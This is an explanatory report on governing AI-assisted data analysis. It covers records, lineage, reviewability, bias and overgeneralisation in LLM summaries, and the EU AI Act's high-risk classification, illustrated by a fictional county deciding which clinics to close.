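# Governing AI-assisted data analysis: records, explanations and responsibility when analysis shapes consequential decisions

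## What AI-assisted analysis is and why its records matter

AI-assisted analysis is work in which an AI system finds, summarises, computes or interprets data that a person then uses. A manager might use a sales forecast, a clinician a summary of a patient's notes, or an official a list of services to cut. Some of these uses inform consequential decisions, which materially affect people's rights, money, health, liberty or access to services. The people affected, and those who check decisions on their behalf, will want to know how the analysis was done, and what they can find out depends on the records kept at the time.

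For years, software automated only small parts of data analysis, such as profiling a dataset in a static report or tuning a statistical model on data that a person had already cleaned. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, the data agent, which is driven by a large language model (software that produces text and code from written instructions) and works on a task over many steps. The agent runs code and database queries and uses the results to choose its next step, until it has produced a cleaned dataset, a chart, a report or a trained model.

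Such agents already do ordinary office work. Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, reported in June that Claude handles 95% of the company's internal business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy in aggregate. AI tools are also common in local government. In the New York State Association of Counties' *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, 63% of 299 employees from 29 counties reported using at least one generative AI tool. Common uses included report writing and research.

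### A county and its clinics

A fictional county, which later sections return to, runs 40 clinics and must close 3. An analyst gives an AI agent 120,000 visit records and asks which clinics are least needed. The agent returns a two-page summary and a ranked table, with Clinic 17 second from the bottom. The board then votes on the closures. The analysis contains a fault that will matter once somebody traces the ranking back to the visit records.

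### From a question to a vote

An analysis runs from choosing data through cleaning, computing, interpreting and writing up to the decision. Before any of that, somebody has to turn the request into something a computer can calculate. The visit records have no column headed "need". Need could mean the number of visits, the number of patients with no other clinic within reach, or how ill those patients are, and each definition could rank the 40 clinics differently. Anthropic has the same difficulty with "active users". Someone must decide which actions count as active, whether to include fraudulent accounts, and how far back to look. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that asks a clarifying question when a request is vague. If nobody replies, it uses a default. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, it might assume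 the last seven or 30 days.

In the county, the analyst made the main choice of data by handing over the visit records, which hold nothing about people who gave up trying to get an appointment. Elsewhere, agents search for the data themselves. OpenAI's agent chooses from some 70,000 datasets, including some that are nearly identical but differ in, for example, whether they include logged-out users. In *A Design Space for Data Agents*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) examine the code of the ten best entries in the KDD Cup 2026, a contest for data agents that they organised. On 33 tasks for which they had a reference list of tables, the winning entry left out a listed table five times. In two of those cases, the missing table got no vote in any of five rounds of selection, so a user who repeated the search and saw the same result would have been falsely reassured.

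Cleaning means removing duplicates, reconciling codes and dealing with blanks. Some systems divide the analysis among several agents. *DSArena* (2026), an evaluation of data science agents, includes one such system, AutoKaggle, which assigns cleaning, feature engineering (deriving new variables from old ones) and modelling to separate agents and tests their code along the way. To compute a result, an agent writes a query or script, runs it and reads the output. If a query returns no rows, OpenAI's agent looks for the faulty filter or join and tries again.

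Many mistakes leave no obvious sign. A join that matches one record to several can inflate a total without making it look wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this a silent failure, meaning that the agent finishes without an error message but its output is wrong or incomplete. At 95% accuracy, one answer in twenty is wrong, and the reader has no way of telling which. Anthropic has added automated reviewers, daily checks against trusted dashboards and human sign-off for anything that goes to its leadership, but writes that it still has no robust solution.

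Interpretation turns a number into a claim. A clinic's low score on some measure might become the claim that the county needs that clinic less, but a sensible person could accept the score and reject the claim. The write-up then compresses both into two pages, and a board member who reads only those pages sees the claim without the choices behind it.

Practitioners and researchers disagree about how much room these choices leave for different answers. Anthropic holds that an analytics question often has one correct answer from one correct source, while Zhou and colleagues write that a task rarely has a single canonical solution. Both can be right because they have different questions in mind. A company can appoint an owner for "weekly active users", fix the definition and score an agent against it, as Anthropic does with its sets of test questions. Nobody has fixed a definition of "least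 needed" for the county, so an agent's high score on well-defined business metrics is weak evidence that its ranking of clinic 17 is sound.

### Logs, lineage and explanations

A log is a time-ordered record of events, such as prompts, queries, code runs and outputs, and a trace is the full log of one AI session. From either, a reader learns what happened. Zhou and colleagues write an agent's run as a sequence:

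(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

Here aᵢ is the action at step i, oᵢ the observation returned, Dᵢ the data after the action, and R the final product. The observation shows only part of the data. For example, an agent that deletes rows might get back a count and a few samples. A trace that records every action and observation can therefore lack the data themselves. Without Dᵢ, or a way to rebuild it by rerunning the steps, nobody can check what the deletion removed.

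Lineage is the chain from source data through every transformation to a result. Unlike a log, which is ordered by time, it is ordered by what depends on what. Suppose the county's agent tried four queries and built the table from the last. The log would contain all four queries, but the table's lineage would contain only the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of heart patients, in which a cleaning step filled in six missing values. The lineage graph links the clean table to the raw one through that step, so a later user can learn that nobody observed those six values.

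Lineage also helps show how far repeated runs confirm one another. Li and colleagues examined ten contest entries. Six carried prepared evidence, such as tables of facts from documents, from one attempt to the next, and four of those six also kept a link to the evidence's source or to the tool that produced it. Attempts that share a table also share its errors, so a checker needs to see that the table is shared to know to discount their agreement.

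Writers define "provenance" and "lineage" in incompatible ways. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, use "provenance" for the origin and creation of data and "lineage" for its transformation over time, and they consider it a mistake to treat the two as synonyms. Darapaneni and colleagues use "provenance" for a broader record that includes lineage, ownership, custody and legal rights. This report uses "lineage" for the whole chain from source to result, because a person checking a result needs both ends of it. It uses "provenance" only when quoting theory and in the names of standards such as PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's model for records of this kind.

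An explanation gives reasons for an output. It is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and many explanations do not. Hohensinner and colleagues describe explaining as an active process, often after the fact, that produces reasons a person can understand. This process does not guarantee that those reasons are the ones that produced the output. OpenAI's agent shows a summary of its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results. This pairing is sensible because the summary is quick to read and a doubtful reader can check it against the results.

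When a record is written also matters, because a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation, even if it is accurate (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). Brandes also distinguishes two senses of "why": how the agent came to rank clinic 17 near the bottom, and what justifies closing a clinic because of its low rank. Even a perfect log of the agent's session need not contain that justification.

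### When an output is reviewable

An organisation can keep logs, lineage and explanations and still have nothing that anyone could check. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed that record-keeping should aim for reviewability. They took the idea from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts well before the choice is made and includes its effects. They therefore wanted records of the human side as well as the technical one, including who commissioned the system and why, what data went into it, and what people did with the output. Their definition of automated decision-making includes systems that only supply information to a human decision-maker, so it would cover the county's agent even though board members cast every vote.

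Cobbe and colleagues doubt that explanations of a model are enough on their own, because problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions around its use. The clinic case supports their view, since someone could faithfully explain every position in the ranking without addressing whether visit records were the right thing to rank by.

In the narrower sense used here, an output is reviewable if a competent person who did not produce it can use the record to find its errors in the time available. A trace of several thousand lines that arrives the evening before the vote is no use to anybody, even if it is complete. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can obscure a process. Gaps in the record also do damage, and they call the result "unwitting opacity" when the people running a process never think to record its organisational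 side. *Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes between records produced by an algorithmic system and records about it. Software can write the agent's trace as it runs, but a note of why the analyst chose visit records exists only if the analyst writes one.

A record can also have every field but contain nothing useful. Brandes ran an automatic format check on synthetic decision records, and it accepted one whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. It would also have accepted a false record. Only a reader can judge whether the entries are specific enough to use, and checking the record alone cannot establish whether they are true.

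### Three questions

Some AI output reaches decision-makers without review. In *AI in Local Government*, an interview from ICMA, the association of city and county managers, Gerald Young of MissionSquare Research Institute discusses a survey of about 2,000 US state and local government employees. Of those surveyed, 28% said that AI results are rarely or never reviewed. Young worries that an unreviewed report could go to a city council, and that an official later asked about its methodology could only reply, "AI did it for me".

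That official has no record to offer. Suppose the county did have one, including the agent's full trace. Would it make the ranking reviewable, so that a competent outsider could find the fault in the few days before a board meeting?

Another question is where the agent's help ended and judgement began. The analyst may believe that the agent only counted, while the board may believe that the analyst chose what to count. Judgement is a choice between defensible alternatives that the data alone do not settle, and "least needed" called for several such choices. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step between, at which a disputable claim became an accepted status. In the county, that is the step from "low in the agent's table" to "least needed", and from there to "close".

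If both are mistaken, who is accountable for the choice? Cobbe and colleagues follow the public administration scholar Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship in which an actor must account for its conduct to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. Patients of clinic 17 can question the board. The board can blame the analyst, and the analyst can blame the agent, but the agent cannot bear any consequences.

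## Telling retrieval and summary from judgement

The board can hold the analyst to account for a choice only if somebody has noticed it. The county's two-page report presents what the agent found, what it condensed and what it evaluated in the same confident prose, so somebody has to separate the three.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, faced an earlier version of this problem in cockpits and control rooms. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an air traffic system might gather radar data and predict conflicts by itself but leave every instruction to the controller.

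Automation seems to become riskier when it goes beyond supporting analysis and begins to select actions. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance, but worsened performance when the automation failed and left people less aware of their situation. These harms were most likely once automation passed that point. Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of this line of research, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and closing clinics is complex. The stages are still useful terms for describing automation, but the pooled experiments are weak evidence that everything short of a recommendation is safe.

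Language models also blur the first two stages. The scheme works well when acquisition produces something a person can inspect before analysis begins. For example, a database query returns unchanged rows, and a later step counts them. But if an analyst asks a language model what patients say about clinic 17, the model finds, selects, condenses and words the material in one step. It returns a paragraph, without a list of the complaints it left out. An agent that runs queries leaves intermediate results in its trace, but the same problem arises when the model writes about those results.

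Many tools show the user even less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes systems that automate a whole analysis, such as finding students who need help, so that the user can only accept or reject a recommendation. None of the studies behind those systems investigated whether users wanted that.

Four tests, applied in order, can help distinguish retrieval and summary from judgement and show how much checking an output needs. The first two ask whether the output contains anything absent from the source and whether it selects or evaluates. These determine what to call the output. The other two ask whether the user still sees the source and whether a different output would have changed the decision. These determine how closely someone should check it.

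### Does the output contain text or numbers absent from the source?

If every word and figure in the output also appears in the source, the output is retrieval. Software can run this test by matching strings, which takes very little computation, and two people who run it will get the same answer. The test also detects invented facts, the error language models are best known for.

A failed match proves little, because a correct total and a fair paraphrase are both absent from the source. The more serious weakness is that matching cannot detect omission. Omission was the main problem when Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real care records. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each in which only the person's gender differed. Four models then summarised both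 versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. The standard was counterfactual fairness:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here A is the person's gender, X is everything else in the record, and Ŷ(a′) is the output if only the gender were changed to a′. Replacing "Mr Smith" with "Mrs Smith" should not change the chance of any given output. Two summaries rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared their sentiment, themes and word counts.

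Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries of men and women. Google's Gemma used 15,065 physical health terms in its summaries of men and 14,391 in its summaries of the same records rewritten as women's, a gap of about 5%. The gap for mental health terms was about 8%. These overall gaps are modest, but some pairs of summaries differ sharply. In one pair, Gemma's summaries described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

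Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms that a model might have invented, and found 18 inventions in about 1.6 million opportunities. A check for invented diagnoses would therefore have passed almost all of these summaries. Rickman did not test whether care managers would have allocated less care to the women, but argues that they might, because care managers form impressions of urgency from such notes.

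More recent models invent little information but still omit some. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about research papers on microbes and cancer without any hallucinations or distortions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most omissions of the four models tested. The models also tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model to check the first is a poor way to find what is missing.

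An organisation could try to avoid the problem by allowing only extractive summaries, which copy whole sentences from the source, but a person or program would still have to choose which sentences to copy. The summaries would also be lower in quality. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a 2026 benchmark of 62 summarisation models, traditional extractive methods scored significantly worse than general-purpose language models.

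### Does it select, weight, rank or evaluate?

This test finds judgements that string matching misses, such as the use of the word "complex" in one person's summary but not in another's. Some signs of judgement are visible in the text, such as an order of importance, a superlative or a "should".

Every summary selects, so a strict reader will count every summary as judgement. It helps to ask who set the criterion for selection. An analyst who requests all complaints from 2025 in date order has chosen the year and the order. If the analyst requests "the main concerns" instead, the model determines which concerns count as main, and nobody may learn how.

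A summary can also evaluate without using an evaluative word. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It coded conclusions as generalised if they made an unquantified claim about a whole category, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option".

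Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained more:

| Model | Generalised conclusions after a plain request | After an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction to be accurate worsened the results of every model in the table except Claude, so an office should not rely on such an instruction as a safeguard. But when Peters and Chin-Yee lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of the text, from 0.7 to zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion fell by 76%.

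These figures overstate the harm, because a change of tense alone was enough to count. "Is common" in place of "was frequent" will mislead few doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original text as their baseline and did not check whether the broader claim was true. The change from description to advice matters most for decisions, because it goes beyond analysis to selecting an action, but it was rare. In the four older models, it occurred in at most 10 of 200 summaries under any prompt. However, the reassuring result for Claude is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the originals, and the difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

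The same broad sentence can also mean different things to different readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" invite overgeneralisation, especially when audiences interpret them differently. A clinician and a retired accountant on the county's board could take different claims from the same line of a summary.

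Summaries can also change the tone of their source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models tested. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down its own results by type of change. Most changes were to or from neutral, and at most 2.2% of product review summaries turned a negative review positive. Another language model classified the sentiments, so some of the measured changes may be classification errors. Even so, a summary that makes angry complaints neutral includes a judgement about how much weight they deserve.

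### Does the user still see the source?

Anyone can check whether the decision-maker had the source in view by looking at what they received. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens drew a related distinction within the acquisition stage between highlighting, which leaves the raw data in view, and filtering, which removes some of it from view. A reader who can see the source can at least notice an omission.

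Whether they do depends partly on what they read first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products on five-point scales. Participants saw a product description, followed by an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order. The researchers reversed the judgements in real Amazon summaries by hand, so that some summaries conflicted with the reviews.

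By the study's regression estimates, a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction if they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. Access to the source therefore corrected for the summary, at least among people who had just read four short reviews in a paid survey. But for board members with several hundred complaints to read before a meeting that evening, the test should be whether they could read enough of them in time to disagree with the summary. The finding does suggest that an easy precaution is to put a sample of the original complaints before the summary in the board's papers.

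Being able to open the source is a weaker condition than having it in view, but it still helps. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the amount a summary removes matters less than whether a reader can recover it. They want AI literature tools to report both. In the county, linking a theme to the 14 complaints behind it would make it easier to recover what the summary left out. The same question arises for officials who use AI summaries to help decide asylum claims.

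### Would a different output have changed the decision?

An output had material influence if it could have changed the decision. This test is closest to what patients care about, and it means staff need not worry about a clumsy summary that nobody relied on. It also applies to retrieval, even when the results pass the content tests, because a search that returns genuine records but misses a third of them can change a vote.

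Its weakness is that nobody can observe what would have been decided with a different output, and decision-makers can't reliably report their own reasons. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues consistently judged the customer reviews more helpful than the AI summaries, although the summaries sometimes affected their ratings more. A board member may likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that a summary made no difference.

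Experiments can measure influence that people fail to report. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by the team that measured changes in sentiment. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, against 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers report this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. They also chose examples with extreme changes of framing, so the result shows how much a badly distorted summary can influence people but provides little evidence about an average one.

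An office can make the test more practical by having decision-makers write down a provisional view, and what would change it, before they read the output. It can also use Rickman's method of altering a detail that should be irrelevant. Alessa and colleagues found that about 10% of summaries favoured the earlier parts of the text, so the county's analyst could move the complaints about clinic 17 from the end of the file to the beginning and ask for the summary again. If the account of clinic 17 changes, the analyst learns that the tool may be sensitive to order before the board relies on it.

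### Which results hold for current models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Rickman's counts come from a small version of Gemma released in 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same gender-swap test for summaries by 2026 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did so well in the tests for invented content, date from 2025. The closest recent work covers other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on the treatment of pain. It reports that earlier clinical audits mostly found bias but measured different things. One of them, FairMedQA, found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups across twelve models. These findings give reason to expect some bias in clinical summaries, but they don't show how much.

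So neither 26% nor 73% is a reliable error rate for a tool bought this year. Peters and Chin-Yee's claim that newer models overgeneralise more is also a poor guide to current models. In their own data, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised conclusions, compared with 65 from the older ChatGPT-4o.

Findings about readers should stay valid for longer. The participants in *First Impressions* responded to the wording and placement of summaries that researchers had edited by hand, so a better model would not have changed the result. Even a better model will have to leave something out of a summary, though it may select better what to omit.

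Differences between models probably persist too, so the choice of model matters. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary on Rickman's results, calls that choice a clinical decision. Someone should certainly be responsible for it, but a model that shows no bias on one kind of text may show bias on another. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3, which showed none in the London study, when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia content. An office can therefore rely only on tests that use its own documents and its own version of the model, repeated after each update. Rickman's code is public, which makes this testing easier.

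### Four requests about the clinics

Suppose the county's analyst had made four separate requests to the agent. The tests sort them as follows.

| Request | Anything new? | Selects or evaluates? | Source in view? | Could it change the vote? | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find clinic 17's visit records | No | Only by the analyst's filter | Yes | Yes, if records are missing | Retrieval |
| Summarise patient complaints | Yes | Yes, in content and tone | For the analyst, but perhaps not the board | Yes, if the board relies on it | Summary, or decision support if it scores or rates the complaints |
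| Rank the clinics | Yes | Yes | The table, but not the records behind it | Yes, near the cut-off | Decision support |
| Recommend closures | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Decision support on a matter of judgement |

A search is retrieval only if the analyst sets the filter, as in "Find the visits to clinic 17 between January and June." "Find the relevant visits" calls for judgement, even if every record comes back unaltered, because the agent has to decide which visits are relevant. To check retrieval, the analyst can compare the number of records returned with the number that should exist, which takes minutes.

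The complaints are the hardest to classify. *REFER* (2025) notes that language models often fail to represent the full range of views when they summarise opinions. To make summaries fairer, it proposes prompting the model to reason about frequencies. This should help a reader see how common each view is, but frequency may be the wrong guide for this decision. If 300 patients complain about waiting times and six write that they have no bus to any other clinic, a summary by frequency would lead with the waiting times and might drop the six letters, which bear more directly on whether to close the clinic. Someone has to decide that the rare complaint matters more, but a reader of the model's summary won't see that this decision was needed.

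Material influence in the ranking is concentrated around the cut-off. If a different definition of need moved clinic 17 up two places from second-last, it would leave the bottom three. A two-place move near the top of the table would affect nobody. A reviewer short of time should start with the clinics on either side of the cut-off.

A ranking is closer to a recommendation than the names suggest. If a board has to close three clinics and receives a table ranking them all, it has in effect received a recommendation to close the bottom three, whatever the table's heading. The stricter label of recommendation therefore still applies when the analyst asks only for the table and leaves out the sentence naming the clinics to close.

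### The objection that people's summaries select too

Officials have always left things out of briefing notes, and few organisations audit those notes as decisions. Scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too. Even the commentary on Rickman's study is partly wrong in describing Gemma as recasting women's physical complaints as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Rickman found that Gemma used mental health terms more often for men, and that the word "emotional" was associated with summaries about women in an older model, BART.

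Without an AI summary, the file may also go unread. Care records can span decades, and Rickman notes cases of avoidable harm in which workers did not know about important details in their own records. Treating every summary as decision support would make this worse. If a department produced 200 summaries a week and each took 20 minutes to check against its source, checking them would take 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. Staff under that load would start signing without reading, and the important summaries would get no more attention than the rest.

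The objection is right about volume, but it understates two differences. A manager can ask the colleague who left out a complaint why they did so, and get an answer. A model's bias also affects every file it summarises, not just one colleague's files. On quality, the evidence favours at least some human writers. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. But experts write the *Journal Watch* summaries for other experts, and a press office might have done no better than the models.

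A better way to handle the problem of volume is to apply stricter controls where AI has more influence on the decision. *Organizational Governance for AI-Assisted Analysis*, a chapter of guidance for policy and health analysts, sorts uses of AI into acceptable, conditional and non-delegable. Drafting help and restructuring are acceptable with light review. Synthesis across several sources, thematic coding and prioritisation are conditional, and need traceable evidence, disclosure of uncertainty, review by a colleague or supervisor, and sign-off. Policy decisions and the authoritative ranking of options must stay with people. The complaints summary would be conditional. The clinic ranking could be conditional or non-delegable, depending on whether the board treats it as one input or as the final answer.

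The chapter gives no evidence that the scheme reduces errors, and grading by influence seems circular, since influence is the hardest of the four tests to answer. An office can avoid this problem by grading on facts it knows in advance: who will read the output, what else they will have read by then, and whether the decision is consequential. If the complaints summary goes only to an analyst who has already read the complaints, a spot check is enough. If it is the only account of the complaints board members will see before they vote, someone other than the analyst should first read a random sample of the letters and list for the board what the summary left out.

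## Where the law draws the line

Legislators use two kinds of test to decide when an AI output matters enough to regulate. An intended-purpose test is based on what the maker built and sold the system to do, so a regulator can apply it before anyone uses the system. A reliance test is based on how far a decision depended on the output, which nobody can know until people have started making decisions with it. The European Union's AI Act mainly uses an intended-purpose test, while data protection law in the EU and the UK and several American rules mainly use reliance tests.

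Both have obvious weaknesses. A maker can claim a modest purpose for its product while customers use it for something more serious. Reliance is hard to establish even afterwards because, as Wang and colleagues' experiment suggested, people are bad at identifying what influenced them.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, essential public services, migration and justice. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (who develop or market them) and deployers (who use them) have duties that include risk management, logging and human oversight.

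The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Providers could easily abuse this rule if a disclaimer were enough, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take into account the provider's whole presentation. If a vendor markets an agent for every kind of analysis and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A line in the terms of service does not exclude those uses if the vendor's own examples promote them. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reads this as a warning to sellers of general-purpose AI and office copilots.

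A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose a vendor clearly rules out benefits decisions in all its materials, and a council then uses the tool to assess benefit claims. The council has turned a low-risk system into a high-risk one, and Article 25 can make the council responsible as the provider.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions, because such a system usually has no material influence on the decision. Recital 53, part of the act's explanatory preamble, describes a system without material influence as one that does not affect the substance of the decision, and therefore does not affect its outcome.

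The exemption for a narrow procedural task covers work such as turning free text into structured data, detecting duplicates or sorting school applications by the grade applied for. The European Commission excludes value judgements from this exemption. A tool that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful", does more than a procedural task because it affects what the human assessor focuses on.

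The exemption also covers systems that improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. For example, managers might finish their promotion reports, including the ratings, and then have software tidy the language. The Commission points out that legislators chose the word "improve" instead of "review". The exemption therefore does not cover a tool that checks someone's plan and returns a substantially different one, or any change that alters the legal or economic position of the person affected.

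The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions gives software a larger role. The recital's example is a tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The tool may be used only after the teacher has finished grading, and it may compare the grades with earlier ones but not propose new ones. Its output may lead somebody to revise a grade, but a person must first review both the discrepancy and the considerations behind the original grade. The tool should therefore give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

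Finally, a system may perform a preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or linking files, before the assessment begins. Whether it qualifies depends on how close the task is to the human decision. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance can qualify, but one that evaluates the claim or recommends an outcome cannot, even if the official is free to disagree.

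The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its view, a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and there is no separate assessment of risk. But the Commission also wants each condition interpreted in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. A provider therefore has to check its product against the wording of a condition and also consider, before anyone has used the product, how it might influence the outcome.

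### Profiling, human involvement and linked systems

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement about them. In one of the draft's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions, which might qualify as pattern detection. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it cannot be exempt.

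Human involvement does not take a system off the Annex III list, because it does not change the system's purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, after which a case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The software is still high-risk, since a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. High-risk status brings a duty of human oversight, and a provider cannot avoid that status by writing a human check into the instructions.

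Having a human in the loop is not an exemption in itself, but it can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, and several of the draft's exemptions depend on human involvement. The principle is therefore weaker in practice than it sounds.

The Commission also assesses linked systems as a whole. In one of its examples, a tool for courts with many similar cases extracts and clusters the facts of each claim, searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and suggests text for the judgment. Extracting and clustering facts would qualify as preparatory on its own, but not as part of this tool, because the combined output may materially influence the judgment. The same rule applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Components can be excluded only if they are "genuinely separable", a phrase used by both the Commission and the law firm Freshfields.

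In data analysis, a single agent now often finds the records, summarises them and ranks the options. Calling its search step "retrieval" can help someone decide how to check that step, but it does not lower the legal classification of the agent as a whole.

### Search, sorting and summary tools

The draft's examples show where the European Commission would put ordinary analytical work in public offices and courts.

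| Task | Exempt, or not on the list | High-risk, or no longer exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding case law by keyword or general area of law | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case |
| Sorting | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Ranking documents by importance, or hiding some |
| Comparison | Highlighting word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Calling a difference a credibility concern |
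| Answering a case handler | Giving an applicant's age | Answering legal questions about the applicant's eligibility |
| Summary | Writing a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Adding something the applicant did not say, or linking the statements to the law |

For search and sorting, the line again depends largely on whether a person or the tool sets the criterion. A buyer can also use the examples to decide what to check in a demonstration, such as whether the tool ever changes the order of a file or leaves anything out.

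The Commission's treatment of summaries is harder to defend. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who will grant or deny healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Rickman's results undermine the first reason. Gemma only summarised, yet it described men and women with the same care records differently, which can affect the substance of a decision.

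So the exemption depends on the official reading the reports. Reading them uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, which is a strong reason to expect that some officials will not do it. The provider has claimed the exemption before sale and may never find out whether they do. The exemption is more secure in a related example, where software transcribes and summarises a conversation between an applicant and a case handler. The case handler took part, so they can check the summary from memory while it is fresh.

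The draft also seems too lenient on a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence in a court case. The Commission leaves it off the high-risk list, reasoning that it organises material without evaluating it. But two witnesses may put the same meeting on different days. A tool that shows only one date has resolved a conflict in the evidence, unlike one that shows both dates with their sources. The example does not distinguish between these designs, but a final version easily could.

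### Draft guidance and a later deadline

The guidelines are still a draft. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had not published it by early December.

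Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. But Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to use them as their benchmark, so a provider that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the change. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect three days later. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the IAPP writes that the late guidelines played a key role in speeding the amendment through. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use, the European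 Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final date.

Missing technical standards were another reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the act. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. William Fry calls the postponement defensible but a mixed signal, because the duties themselves have hardly changed and take months to put into practice. An office that buys an analysis tool now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect.

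### When a score is the decision

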